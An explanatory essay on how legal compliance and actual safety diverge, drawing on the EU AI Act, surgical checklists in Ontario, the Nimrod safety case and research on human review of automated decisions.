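# Where legal compliance and safety diverge for advanced AI systems

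## What compliance and safety mean, and how they come apart

Laws on artificial intelligence require companies and public bodies to take steps such as testing a system, documenting it, putting a person in charge of it, publishing a policy and reporting accidents. Legal compliance means doing what these binding rules require, as a regulator or court would judge it. Safety means a low probability of serious harm from the system in actual use. Legislators hope that compliance will bring safety, and it often helps somewhat, but it doesn't guarantee it. People who study regulation documented this gap between compliance and safety in slaughterhouses, chemical plants and personnel departments well before anyone wrote a law about AI.

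Compliance and safety can combine in four ways. A system can be compliant and reasonably safe, as when a bank keeps the required records on its credit-scoring model and its loan officers use them to find and fix the model's mistakes. It can be compliant but unsafe, as when an employer has every document in order for its CV-sorting software and assigns a recruiter to approve each ranking, but the recruiter has four hundred to approve in one morning and reads none of them. It can be safe but break the law, as when a university tests its exam-marking software thoroughly and has teachers re-mark a sample every term, but forgets to enter the software in a compulsory register. Finally, it can be both illegal and harmful, like an app that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, which is illegal in the European Union as of 2 December 2026.

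The employer's case is harder for a regulator because the file contains no sign of trouble, while the university risks a fine. Part of the difficulty is that an inspector can give a yes-or-no answer on compliance, but the chance that a hiring tool rejects good applicants changes with every software update and with shifts in the recruiter's workload.

These examples concern the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk: nine banned practices; high-risk uses, such as CV sorting, credit scoring and exam marking, which carry the heaviest duties; limited-risk systems, whose providers mainly have to be transparent with the public; and everything else, which the Act does not regulate. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots. Most of the Act already applies, but the high-risk duties do not. They were due to apply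 on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay fixes nothing, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real".

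### What a rule can command

How far compliance can diverge from safety depends a good deal on what the rule requires. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide an organisation's work into planning, acting and output, and classify rules by the stage at which they intervene. Technology-based rules apply to the acting stage and specify the equipment to use or the steps to follow. Performance-based rules apply to output, setting a required result but leaving the method to the firm. Management-based rules apply to planning. They require the firm to identify its own hazards, choose controls, monitor them and correct failures, while the regulator supplies only general criteria for the plan.

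For AI, it helps to split the technology-based group into equipment and steps, because an inspector can check equipment once, but a step has to be done properly every time.

| What the rule commands | An AI example | What an inspector must establish | Distance from the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specified measure | Build in a stop button | That the button exists and works | Far: someone must notice the danger and press it |
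| A process | Have a person review each rejection | That the review happened, each time, with attention | Nearer, if the reviewer really looks |
| A management plan written by the firm | Write and follow a policy on testing for dangerous abilities | That the plan is sound and that the firm follows it | As near or far as the plan makes it |
| A result | Keep wrongful rejections below a set rate | How often the harm occurs | Closest |

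Compliance is easiest to verify when a rule requires a specified measure. A rule that requires a result is most directly tied to the harm, but with AI the result is often the hardest thing to verify, or can't be verified until the harm has happened.

Coglianese and Lazer turn this trade-off into advice for regulators. If the government can measure the outcome cheaply, it should require a result. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, it can find a good precaution and prescribe it to everyone. If neither condition holds, the firm knows far more than the government about what could go wrong, and requiring it to make a plan puts that knowledge to use. Their example of an outcome too rare to measure is chemical accidents, and one of the American rules on preventing them covers more than 15,000 very different facilities.

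Advanced AI fits that last description fairly well, because its worst harms are rare or have not yet occurred and the technology keeps changing. Marino and Lane (2026) point out in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that by the time human assessors finish checking an AI system, it has probably changed. As one would expect under these conditions, AI laws rely on plans for the most capable models. But Coglianese and Lazer concede in their conclusion that the conditions that rule out the other kinds of rule also make it hard for a government to tell good management from bad.

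Marino and Lane would automate compliance checks with an "Inspector" program that continuously diagnoses breaches and a "Mechanic" program that repairs them. This might well keep the checks from going out of date, but it would not close the gap between compliance and safety. They most want the Inspector to avoid passing a system that breaks the law, so by their standard it would be correct to pass a system that obeys the law but still hurts people.

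### Four ways of parting

An organisation can complete a required procedure without doing the work the procedure is meant to ensure. The recruiter who approves unread rankings does this, as does a surgical team that ticks through a safety checklist without talking. Symbolic compliance means adopting the visible things a law requires, such as policies, officers and reports, without changing practice. Safety theater is a broader term for any measure that appears to protect people without lowering risk, whether or not a law requires it.

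Other rules fail to address the danger even when people follow them sincerely. A law often uses a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the risk. For most of the twentieth century, American meat inspectors examined carcasses by sight and smell, a method that Coglianese and Lazer report was known in the trade as "poke and sniff". Inspectors could catch visibly diseased or spoiled meat this way, but even one who did the job perfectly would still have passed meat contaminated with *Salmonella*, which can't be seen or smelled. AI law also uses proxies, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model.

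Obeying the law can also reduce safety when the law forbids an act that would lower risk, or makes that act legally dangerous. A duty to delete users' data promptly may destroy evidence of a slow-moving fraud, and a law against unauthorised access to computers may deter an outsider from probing a model for flaws.

Finally, a rule may leave a protective act legal but make it unprofitable. Coglianese and Lazer analyze this with a small model of a firm deciding whether to study its own hazards. The study costs *C*. Acting on the findings will bring the firm a gain or loss, *M*, which it learns only after the study, so it has to decide whether to do the study based on the expected value, E(*M*). Without a regulator, the firm does the study if E(*M*) is greater than *C*, and acts on the findings if *M* is positive. Suppose the study has a 10% chance of finding a change that saves the firm $1 million,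 and otherwise finds nothing. E(*M*) is then $100,000, and the study is worth doing if it costs less than that.

Now suppose a regulator can make firms carry out whatever their studies recommend but can't make them do studies. Suppose also that a study has a 10% chance of finding a fix that costs the firm $2 million and benefits only the public. E(*M*) becomes $100,000 minus $200,000, a loss of $100,000 even before the cost of the study, so the firm will choose not to do it. The public loses both the expensive fix and the cheap one that the firm would have made voluntarily. An AI developer faces a similar calculation when it decides whether to test for a dangerous ability and a bad result would trigger costly duties.

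The model's remedy is to add a penalty for failing to study. Coglianese and Lazer think that firms most often want neither to plan nor to act on the plan, so a regulator has to enforce both. To do that, the regulator must be able to tell a serious study from a token one.

### Why firms and regulators drift toward form

Firms have a motive to write a policy document instead of changing how people work, since the document is cheaper. The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career studying why the legal system accepts such documents in American employment law. Anti-discrimination statutes forbid discrimination but specify little about what an employer must do to prevent it, so employers created grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, describes how these structures came to represent compliance,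 first inside the organisations that had invented them and later in court, where lawyers and judges tended to infer from their mere presence that an employer did not discriminate. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of the law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to govern.

*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), summarising Edelman's later book, describes the result as a set of practices that appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change it. A judge would understandably accept these practices, because reading a grievance procedure takes an afternoon, whereas finding out whether complaints get a fair hearing would take months and a good deal of statistical work.

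The AI Act builds in a version of this deference. If a high-risk system conforms to an official European standard, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirement. This could work well if the standards are demanding, but few are available to judge. The European Parliament's research service records that the two standards bodies responsible missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which was one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk duties, and that by October 2026 they had published one standard. It covers the provider's quality management system, which concerns how the company manages itself. Standards that relate more closely to how its products behave are still in preparation.

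Regulators and auditors have their own reasons to prefer form over substance. The accounting scholar Michael Power studied how auditing spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s, and how the demand to make work auditable changed the work. A summary of that research for the REF, Britain's national assessment of universities, gives the example of value-for-money audits, which promised to examine whether policies achieved their aims but in practice tended to examine measurable outputs and cost instead. Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, argues that this effect reinforces itself, because keeping an audit trail disposes people to go on producing auditable accounts.

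Limited skill and time have the same effect on inspectors. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to write hazard plans. It had inspectors in every plant, but Coglianese and Lazer, drawing on government audits, report that those inspectors could judge only whether a plant carried out its plan, not whether the plan was good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said that reviewing all the plans in their areas could take another five years. The Food and Drug Administration, which oversees seafood, visited each processor once a year, and on about half of those visits the production line was not running, so the inspector only read the paperwork.

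### The case for the rules

Formal duties can still be useful. A duty to keep records gives investigators something to work from after an accident. A duty to appoint a responsible person gives someone inside the company the standing to delay a launch, and a budget that is harder to cut than one for a voluntary role. Firms required to study their operations can also find improvements they are glad to make. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but does not require them to follow the plans. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities had carried out at least some of their projects anyway. When the pamphlet *The Audit Explosion* came out, Power wrote in The Independent that demanding audits are often necessary, that fraud and waste flourish without strict outside oversight, and that Britain's error was to let one narrow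 idea of audit crowd out other kinds of accountability.

The best evidence that compulsory planning can improve safety comes from meat plants. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44 of them, usually an incomplete hazard analysis. Yet *Salmonella* in the department's meat samples had fallen by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, and illness from the seven main bacteria that health authorities track fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these are before-and-after figures with no control for other causes. The department had also set limits on *Salmonella* itself alongside the required plans, and those limits may explain part of the improvement. Still, contamination fell while non-compliance was widespread, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such rules produce only paperwork.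 *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, a later and less favourable assessment by Coglianese and Nash, finds that compulsory planning can help but is unlikely to be reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

Defenders of regulation distinguish badly enforced rules from badly designed ones, which critics tend not to do. One way to tell them apart is to imagine perfect enforcement and ask whether the harm would still occur. The seafood inspections were an enforcement problem, because more visits, timed for when the line was running, would have helped a lot. Sight-and-smell inspection was a design problem, because twice as many inspectors would have missed the same bacteria. The case of the recruiter with four hundred unread rankings could be either. If the law requires a review capable of catching mistakes, the employer is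 breaking it and has so far avoided a penalty, which is an enforcement problem. If the law requires only that a person approve each ranking, the employer has complied, and the problem is the rule's design.

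## Compulsory checklists and safety paperwork in surgery and military aviation

Hospitals and air forces have had compulsory safety procedures long enough for researchers and accident investigators to compare compliance records with deaths. In Ontario, hospitals reported near-perfect use of a surgical checklist, but patients died at almost the same rate as before it was introduced. Britain's Ministry of Defence had a completed document arguing that its Nimrod aircraft were safe when one caught fire in mid-air in 2006, killing all 14 people on board.

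### The surgical checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization developed a 19-item checklist for operating theatres. The team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are reminders, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before the incision or counting the sponges afterwards. Others make the team talk, by having everyone in the room give their name and role and having the surgeon describe what could go wrong. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, attributes most surgical errors to failures of communication, leadership and teamwork, so these conversations may matter more than the reminders.

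Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted it and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no control group and recorded few deaths, with fewer than sixty before and about thirty after. The hospitals also received much more than the checklist. The researchers told each one where its care was weak, visited it and required its management to support the project, and a local colleague led the training.

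The WHO estimated that worldwide use of its surgical checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks. Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a checklist, which in practice made it compulsory. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before adoption with three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant.

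If the checklist had cut deaths in Ontario by the same proportion as in the eight hospitals, the death rate would have fallen to about 0.4%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the result is consistent with a modest benefit but not with anything close to a halving.

### Why deaths in Ontario barely fell

Staff in Ontario may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals measured their own compliance, often through an operating-room nurse, and the ministry published each hospital's results. The province-wide figure never fell below 98% after June 2010. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014), an article in The Hospitalist about an editorial by the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape, doubts such figures. When a Dutch hospital made the checklist mandatory, staff completed it in full for only 39% of operations, according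 to a study that Urbach and colleagues cite. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, an observational study, also describes incomplete use, which varied by surgical specialty. If Ontario's operating rooms were similar, some of the reported compliance was symbolic.

In the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell only among patients whose teams completed the whole list. The patients' condition could explain both the incomplete lists and the deaths, since a team rushing to save a dying patient may well skip the list, so this result does not prove that completing it saves lives. Urbach and colleagues think such selection probably accounts for much of the apparent harm from incomplete lists. The same doubt applies to later studies that compare patients or hospitals by checklist use. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital*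 links use to a 62% reduction in deaths, more than one would expect from a checklist alone. *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, a survey of 172 Ethiopian health facilities, links use to lower mortality but not to significantly fewer wound infections.

Training may have been inadequate. Ontario required no formal team training, and *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* contrasts its rapid rollout with a sustained statewide effort in South Carolina, where mortality fell by 22%. However, 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had used a special intervention or educational programme. The problem can't have been a total lack of training, though a short lecture would have counted as a programme.

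Ontario's low starting death rate is a less convincing explanation. About 61% of its procedures were day surgery, compared with about 10% in the eight-hospital study, and a checklist can't save many lives among patients who were very unlikely to die. But Ontario's inpatients started with a death rate of 1.71%, slightly above the rate in the eight hospitals, and it fell only to 1.58%. Among emergency patients, the rate fell from 4.51% to 4.12%. Neither fall was statistically significant. Ontario's hospitals may instead have had better habits to begin with. In the eight hospitals, the share of patients needing antibiotics who got them on time rose from 56% before the checklist to 83% afterwards, and a hospital that already gave them on time had less to gain.

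The 2009 result may also have overstated the checklist's benefit, because people often perform better when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues got similar results whether or not an observer was in the operating room, but the teams knew about the study either way. One of their hospitals in a rich country already carried out all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients. That figure did not change, yet complications there fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Either better conversation within the team or the attention of being studied might explain the drop. Urbach and colleagues also used a before-and-after design, so other changes over time could have affected their results too, but they included nearly every hospital in the province rather than eight that had agreed to take part. Six of the Ontario hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adoption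 and three had significantly more, so the checklist would have looked like a success if only the six had published their results.

The 2009 figures probably overstate the effect of a checklist in an ordinary hospital, and Ontario probably benefited less from it than it could have. Scotland's experience suggests that a national programme can work. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, describes a study of all Scottish acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014 that linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths. Mortality fell much faster while hospitals were introducing the checklist than before, and patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement. This comparison makes the Scottish evidence stronger than most, but the checklist was part of a wider safety programme, and its share of the fall is unknown.

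### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers list the hazards, judge how likely and how serious each one is, and show what keeps it under control. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a British manual on safety cases, explains that they place responsibility on the operator, who understands the system. This is the usual attraction of a management plan, and a safety case is one kind. AI developers' published safety frameworks borrow from the idea of a safety case.

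British regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on one for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft in service since 1969, had already begun. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team the third, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, until March 2005, and cost over £400,000, according to the official review quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*.

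The critical hazard was a hot-air duct close to fuel in the Nimrod's lower fuselage. The duct's surface could reach about 400 degrees, and the crew could not get to that part of the aircraft, which had no automatic fire suppression. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was over Helmand province, Afghanistan, and had just refuelled in the air when the first fire warning sounded. Fuel had most likely overflowed and ignited on the duct. The aircraft exploded about six minutes after the warning.

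The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case listed the duct as Hazard H73. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose at the 2004 handover meetings how much work it had left undone. QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without reading any of the company's reports. The ministry's team did not read them carefully and later classified H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod, but nobody corrected the assessment in response.

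Haddon-Cave called the result a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise, mainly because the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, as it had flown for 30 years. They saw their task as documenting its safety and did not seriously look for reasons to doubt it. They also worked without the people most likely to know better. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had any part in the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed. The ministry accepted the safety case at a PowerPoint session.

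BAE Systems responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The company had a point about the fuel, since most of the wreckage disappeared and investigators had to infer where the leak began. But Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, and concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Wherever the leak began, the unassessed fire hazard should have held up the approval.

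This was partly an enforcement problem, as the ministry's team did not follow its own safety plan and QinetiQ did not do the checks its role required. But Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants with little experience of the equipment wrote long, obscure documents that gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process rather than the argument. Witnesses at an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had made much the same complaints. The same problem has occurred in food safety. Pennington chaired an inquiry into a 2005 outbreak of *E. coli* in South Wales that made 157 people ill and killed one. He found that the butcher responsible had a hazard plan of the kind American meat plants must write. The butcher claimed in the plan to cool meat at a physically impossible speed, and the inspectors did not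 notice.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases, which he considers invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended that the military write its own, give front-line crews and mechanics a major role, keep the documents short, and call them "risk cases". The new name was meant to make people identify which risks are not under control, rather than collect reassuring evidence that an aircraft is safe. According to the Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change*, offshore oil and gas operators' safety cases now run to between 400 and 800 pages, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one.

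### Telling a useful checklist from an empty one

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes safety work, which is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as an audit or a risk assessment, from the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury. Because the safety of work is hard to measure, organizations tend to rely on evidence of safety work instead. Ontario's 98% compliance figure and the Nimrod safety case were both evidence of safety work.

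Rae and Provan don't conclude that organisations should stop doing this paperwork. An airline or hospital that could not show outsiders it was doing enough for safety would not be able to operate, so the paperwork serves a purpose even when it prevents no injuries. Organisations therefore have good reason to continue with paperwork that no longer protects anyone, and the people who produce it may not notice that it has stopped doing so. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) studied safety staff at work in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*. They found that staff often could not state an objective for their tasks, and that staff found it harder to change physical conditions than to do administrative work.

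An inspector can still learn a good deal by checking a few conditions:

1. The people doing the dangerous job know what the document tells them to look for. The inspector can ask a nurse or a mechanic without warning. At the Nimrod's home base, most people would have failed this test at once.
2. The procedure sometimes stops the job. There should be records of operations delayed or aircraft grounded because of an item on the list. If there are none after thousands of uses, either nothing ever goes wrong or nobody is really checking.
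3. Someone independent watches people use it, and the rate they observe is close to the rate the organisation reports.
4. Nobody can approve the work while a serious hazard remains open. The inspector can count the open entries and compare the list of hazards with recent faults. In early 2005 this would have turned up both H73 and the ruptured duct.
5. Someone counts the harm before and after, and compares it with a group that did not adopt the procedure. A single hospital has too few deaths to learn much from them, but it can count something more common, such as patients who don't get their antibiotics on time.

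## Human sign-off on automated decisions about people

Human sign-off is a requirement that a person approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. Legislators use it for decisions such as refusing a loan, rejecting a job applicant or stopping a benefit. A person who signs off on a credit score or a ranking has to work out whether it is wrong without a list of things to check. Reviewers often do this badly, but they do better when they have information about the case that the system lacks.

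### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has consented. Because the right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation that has an employee approve each output can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply.

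The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. The agency calculated the score and the lender decided on the loan, so a human appeared to make the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the court considered the whole lending process. It treated the score as an automated decision if the lender relied on it decisively, even if the lender's staff had real power to decide otherwise.

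Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these and other duties for high-risk systems.

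*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) observes that Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a supervisor who monitors a running system and can really intervene may protect people better than an employee who approves every output unread, although the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to favour the employee. The two laws also apply separately. In Laux and Ruschemeier's view, a company could meet all the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under Article 22.

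Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. An organisation may make such decisions if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C, which require it to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

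The same Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity but never used it.

### How a nominal reviewer changes the legal position

If a company's software rejects a thousand job applicants in Britain without human involvement, all of them are entitled to the Article 22C safeguards. If the company pays someone to click "reject" each time, it can claim that a person made the decisions and that the safeguards don't apply, even though the software produced the same results. *Humanwashing* (2026) raises this concern about decisions that lose the GDPR's protection because a human took part. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government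 Algorithms*, argues that rules against "solely" automated decisions give organisations an incentive to add superficial reviewers.

For its report *Recruitment rewired*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their recruitment software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose who went through. The report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* gives a case study in which the software labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones, who have the most to gain from a second opinion, before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red candidates' rejections solely automated, although a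 human clicked the button.

The employers took part voluntarily and the regulator did not audit them, so the report can't establish how common the practice is across Britain. If anything, the volunteers were probably more confident than average that they were obeying the law.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, would make nominal review of automated decision-making (ADM) much harder to defend. For every decision, a reviewer must consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough. By this standard, the recruiter who approves four hundred unread rankings in a morning has made four hundred automated decisions, and the employer is breaking the law unless it provides the required safeguards. Enforcement could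 address that failure, but it can't make reviewers good at spotting mistakes, and considerable research suggests that even attentive reviewers are bad at it.

### How well reviewers catch errors

Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. According to Green, most evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight these policies expect. Green also finds that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, because officials and the public assume that someone will catch the mistakes.

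One of Green's examples of the second flaw is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The court acknowledged doubts about the score's accuracy and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can't improve sentencing unless it changes some sentences. If the court didn't trust the score to do that, it had little reason to let judges consider it.

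Many studies of automation bias provide evidence of the first flaw. This bias takes two forms: a person may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or may follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Police in London made the second kind of error with live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. Officers were there to check the system's matches and were free to reject them, but field research by Fussey and Murray, cited by Green, found that they judged matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

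Doctors have the same tendency. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised trial by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI help to automation bias. Because this is only a share of those errors, it does not show whether the clinicians made more or fewer mistakes with the AI than without it.

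People also reject good advice from algorithms, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Green cites studies from several American jurisdictions in which judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. The judges' discretion also added bias, as they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

European Commission researchers ran the largest experiment on whether overseers stop discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game that tested whether they would repay a loan. They used the results to train AI models to predict who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" ones did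 not.

The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some decided alone, some with advice from a fair model and some with advice from a generic one. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

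The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model, which favoured men, turned it into discrimination against women. The generic model's bias affected the outcome even though the professionals often rejected advice. Even when the model gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the pattern as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

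Two features of the experiment may have made oversight harder than it is in a real office. The professionals saw the same facts about each applicant as the model did, so they had no independent way to find its mistakes. The generic models also predicted performance somewhat better than the fair ones, so anyone trying to earn more had a reason to follow them. But real banks and employers also reward performance, and in follow-up interviews participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

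### The child-welfare hotline

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each case from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. It labels the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate one. For a time the tool miscalculated some inputs, often reading them as zero, so the score staff saw was sometimes too high or too low.

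De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what each score should have been and compared it with what staff did. Staff overrode the tool and did not investigate in 34% of all the cases it labelled mandatory, and in 43% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake, even though every override needed a supervisor's approval.

Staff did better still when the tool's score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that staff had noticed real problems.

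De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that staff had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, including facts that the tool was misreading. Staff had also learned the job before the tool existed. They may not have suspected a fault, since someone who has just read a family's history will respond to it whatever the score is. The professionals in the European experiment had no comparable basis for their judgments.

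The study has limits. It counted a score as wrong if the score differed from what the tool should have calculated, but even a correctly calculated score could be wrong about the child. Staff still investigated more than half of the cases the tool had mislabelled as mandatory. The researchers could not vary the working conditions to test which ones helped, and they wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Green acknowledges the hotline result but cites other research in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse. Both findings are plausible, because reviewers with independent information may notice errors that reviewers with only the machine's output would miss.

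### What an override rate shows

The override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change or reject, is easy to calculate but doesn't show whether review works. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong. Reviewers override 300 of the 10,000, a rate of 3%. Sixty of these overrides fix errors, and the other 240 replace correct decisions with wrong ones. Review has then increased the number of errors from 500 to 680 (500 − 60 + 240).

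These reviewers have some skill, since they override 12% of the wrong decisions (60 of 500) but only about 2.5% of the right ones (240 of 9,500). They still do harm because right decisions outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so they spoil more decisions than they fix. Other reviewers could have the same overall override rate with very different results.

| Reviewers | Overrides | Errors fixed | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors afterwards |
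|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Pick cases at random | 300 | 15 | 285 | 770 |
| Have some skill, as in the example | 300 | 60 | 240 | 680 |
| Have more skill | 300 | 200 | 100 | 400 |

More generally, let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *w* the share of wrong decisions that reviewers override, and *r* the share of right decisions that they override. If each decision is simply right or wrong, and an override reverses it, review reduces errors only when

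*w* × *e* > *r* × (1 − *e*).

When 5% of decisions are wrong, reviewers reduce the total number of mistakes only if they are more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. When 30% are wrong, a little over twice as likely is enough. Review therefore becomes harder to justify on grounds of accuracy as the system improves. Green makes the related point that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Staff in the hotline study overrode wrong labels more often than right ones, which is evidence of skill. That alone does not establish that their overrides reduced the total number of mistakes, because the ratio may have been too low.

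If a system is known to make errors, an override rate of zero over thousands of decisions means that reviewers corrected none of them. If nobody knows the error rate, zero could also mean that the system was right every time. A rate above zero shows that reviewers sometimes disagree with the system, which helps an organisation argue that a person really took part, but it doesn't show that the reviewers were right.

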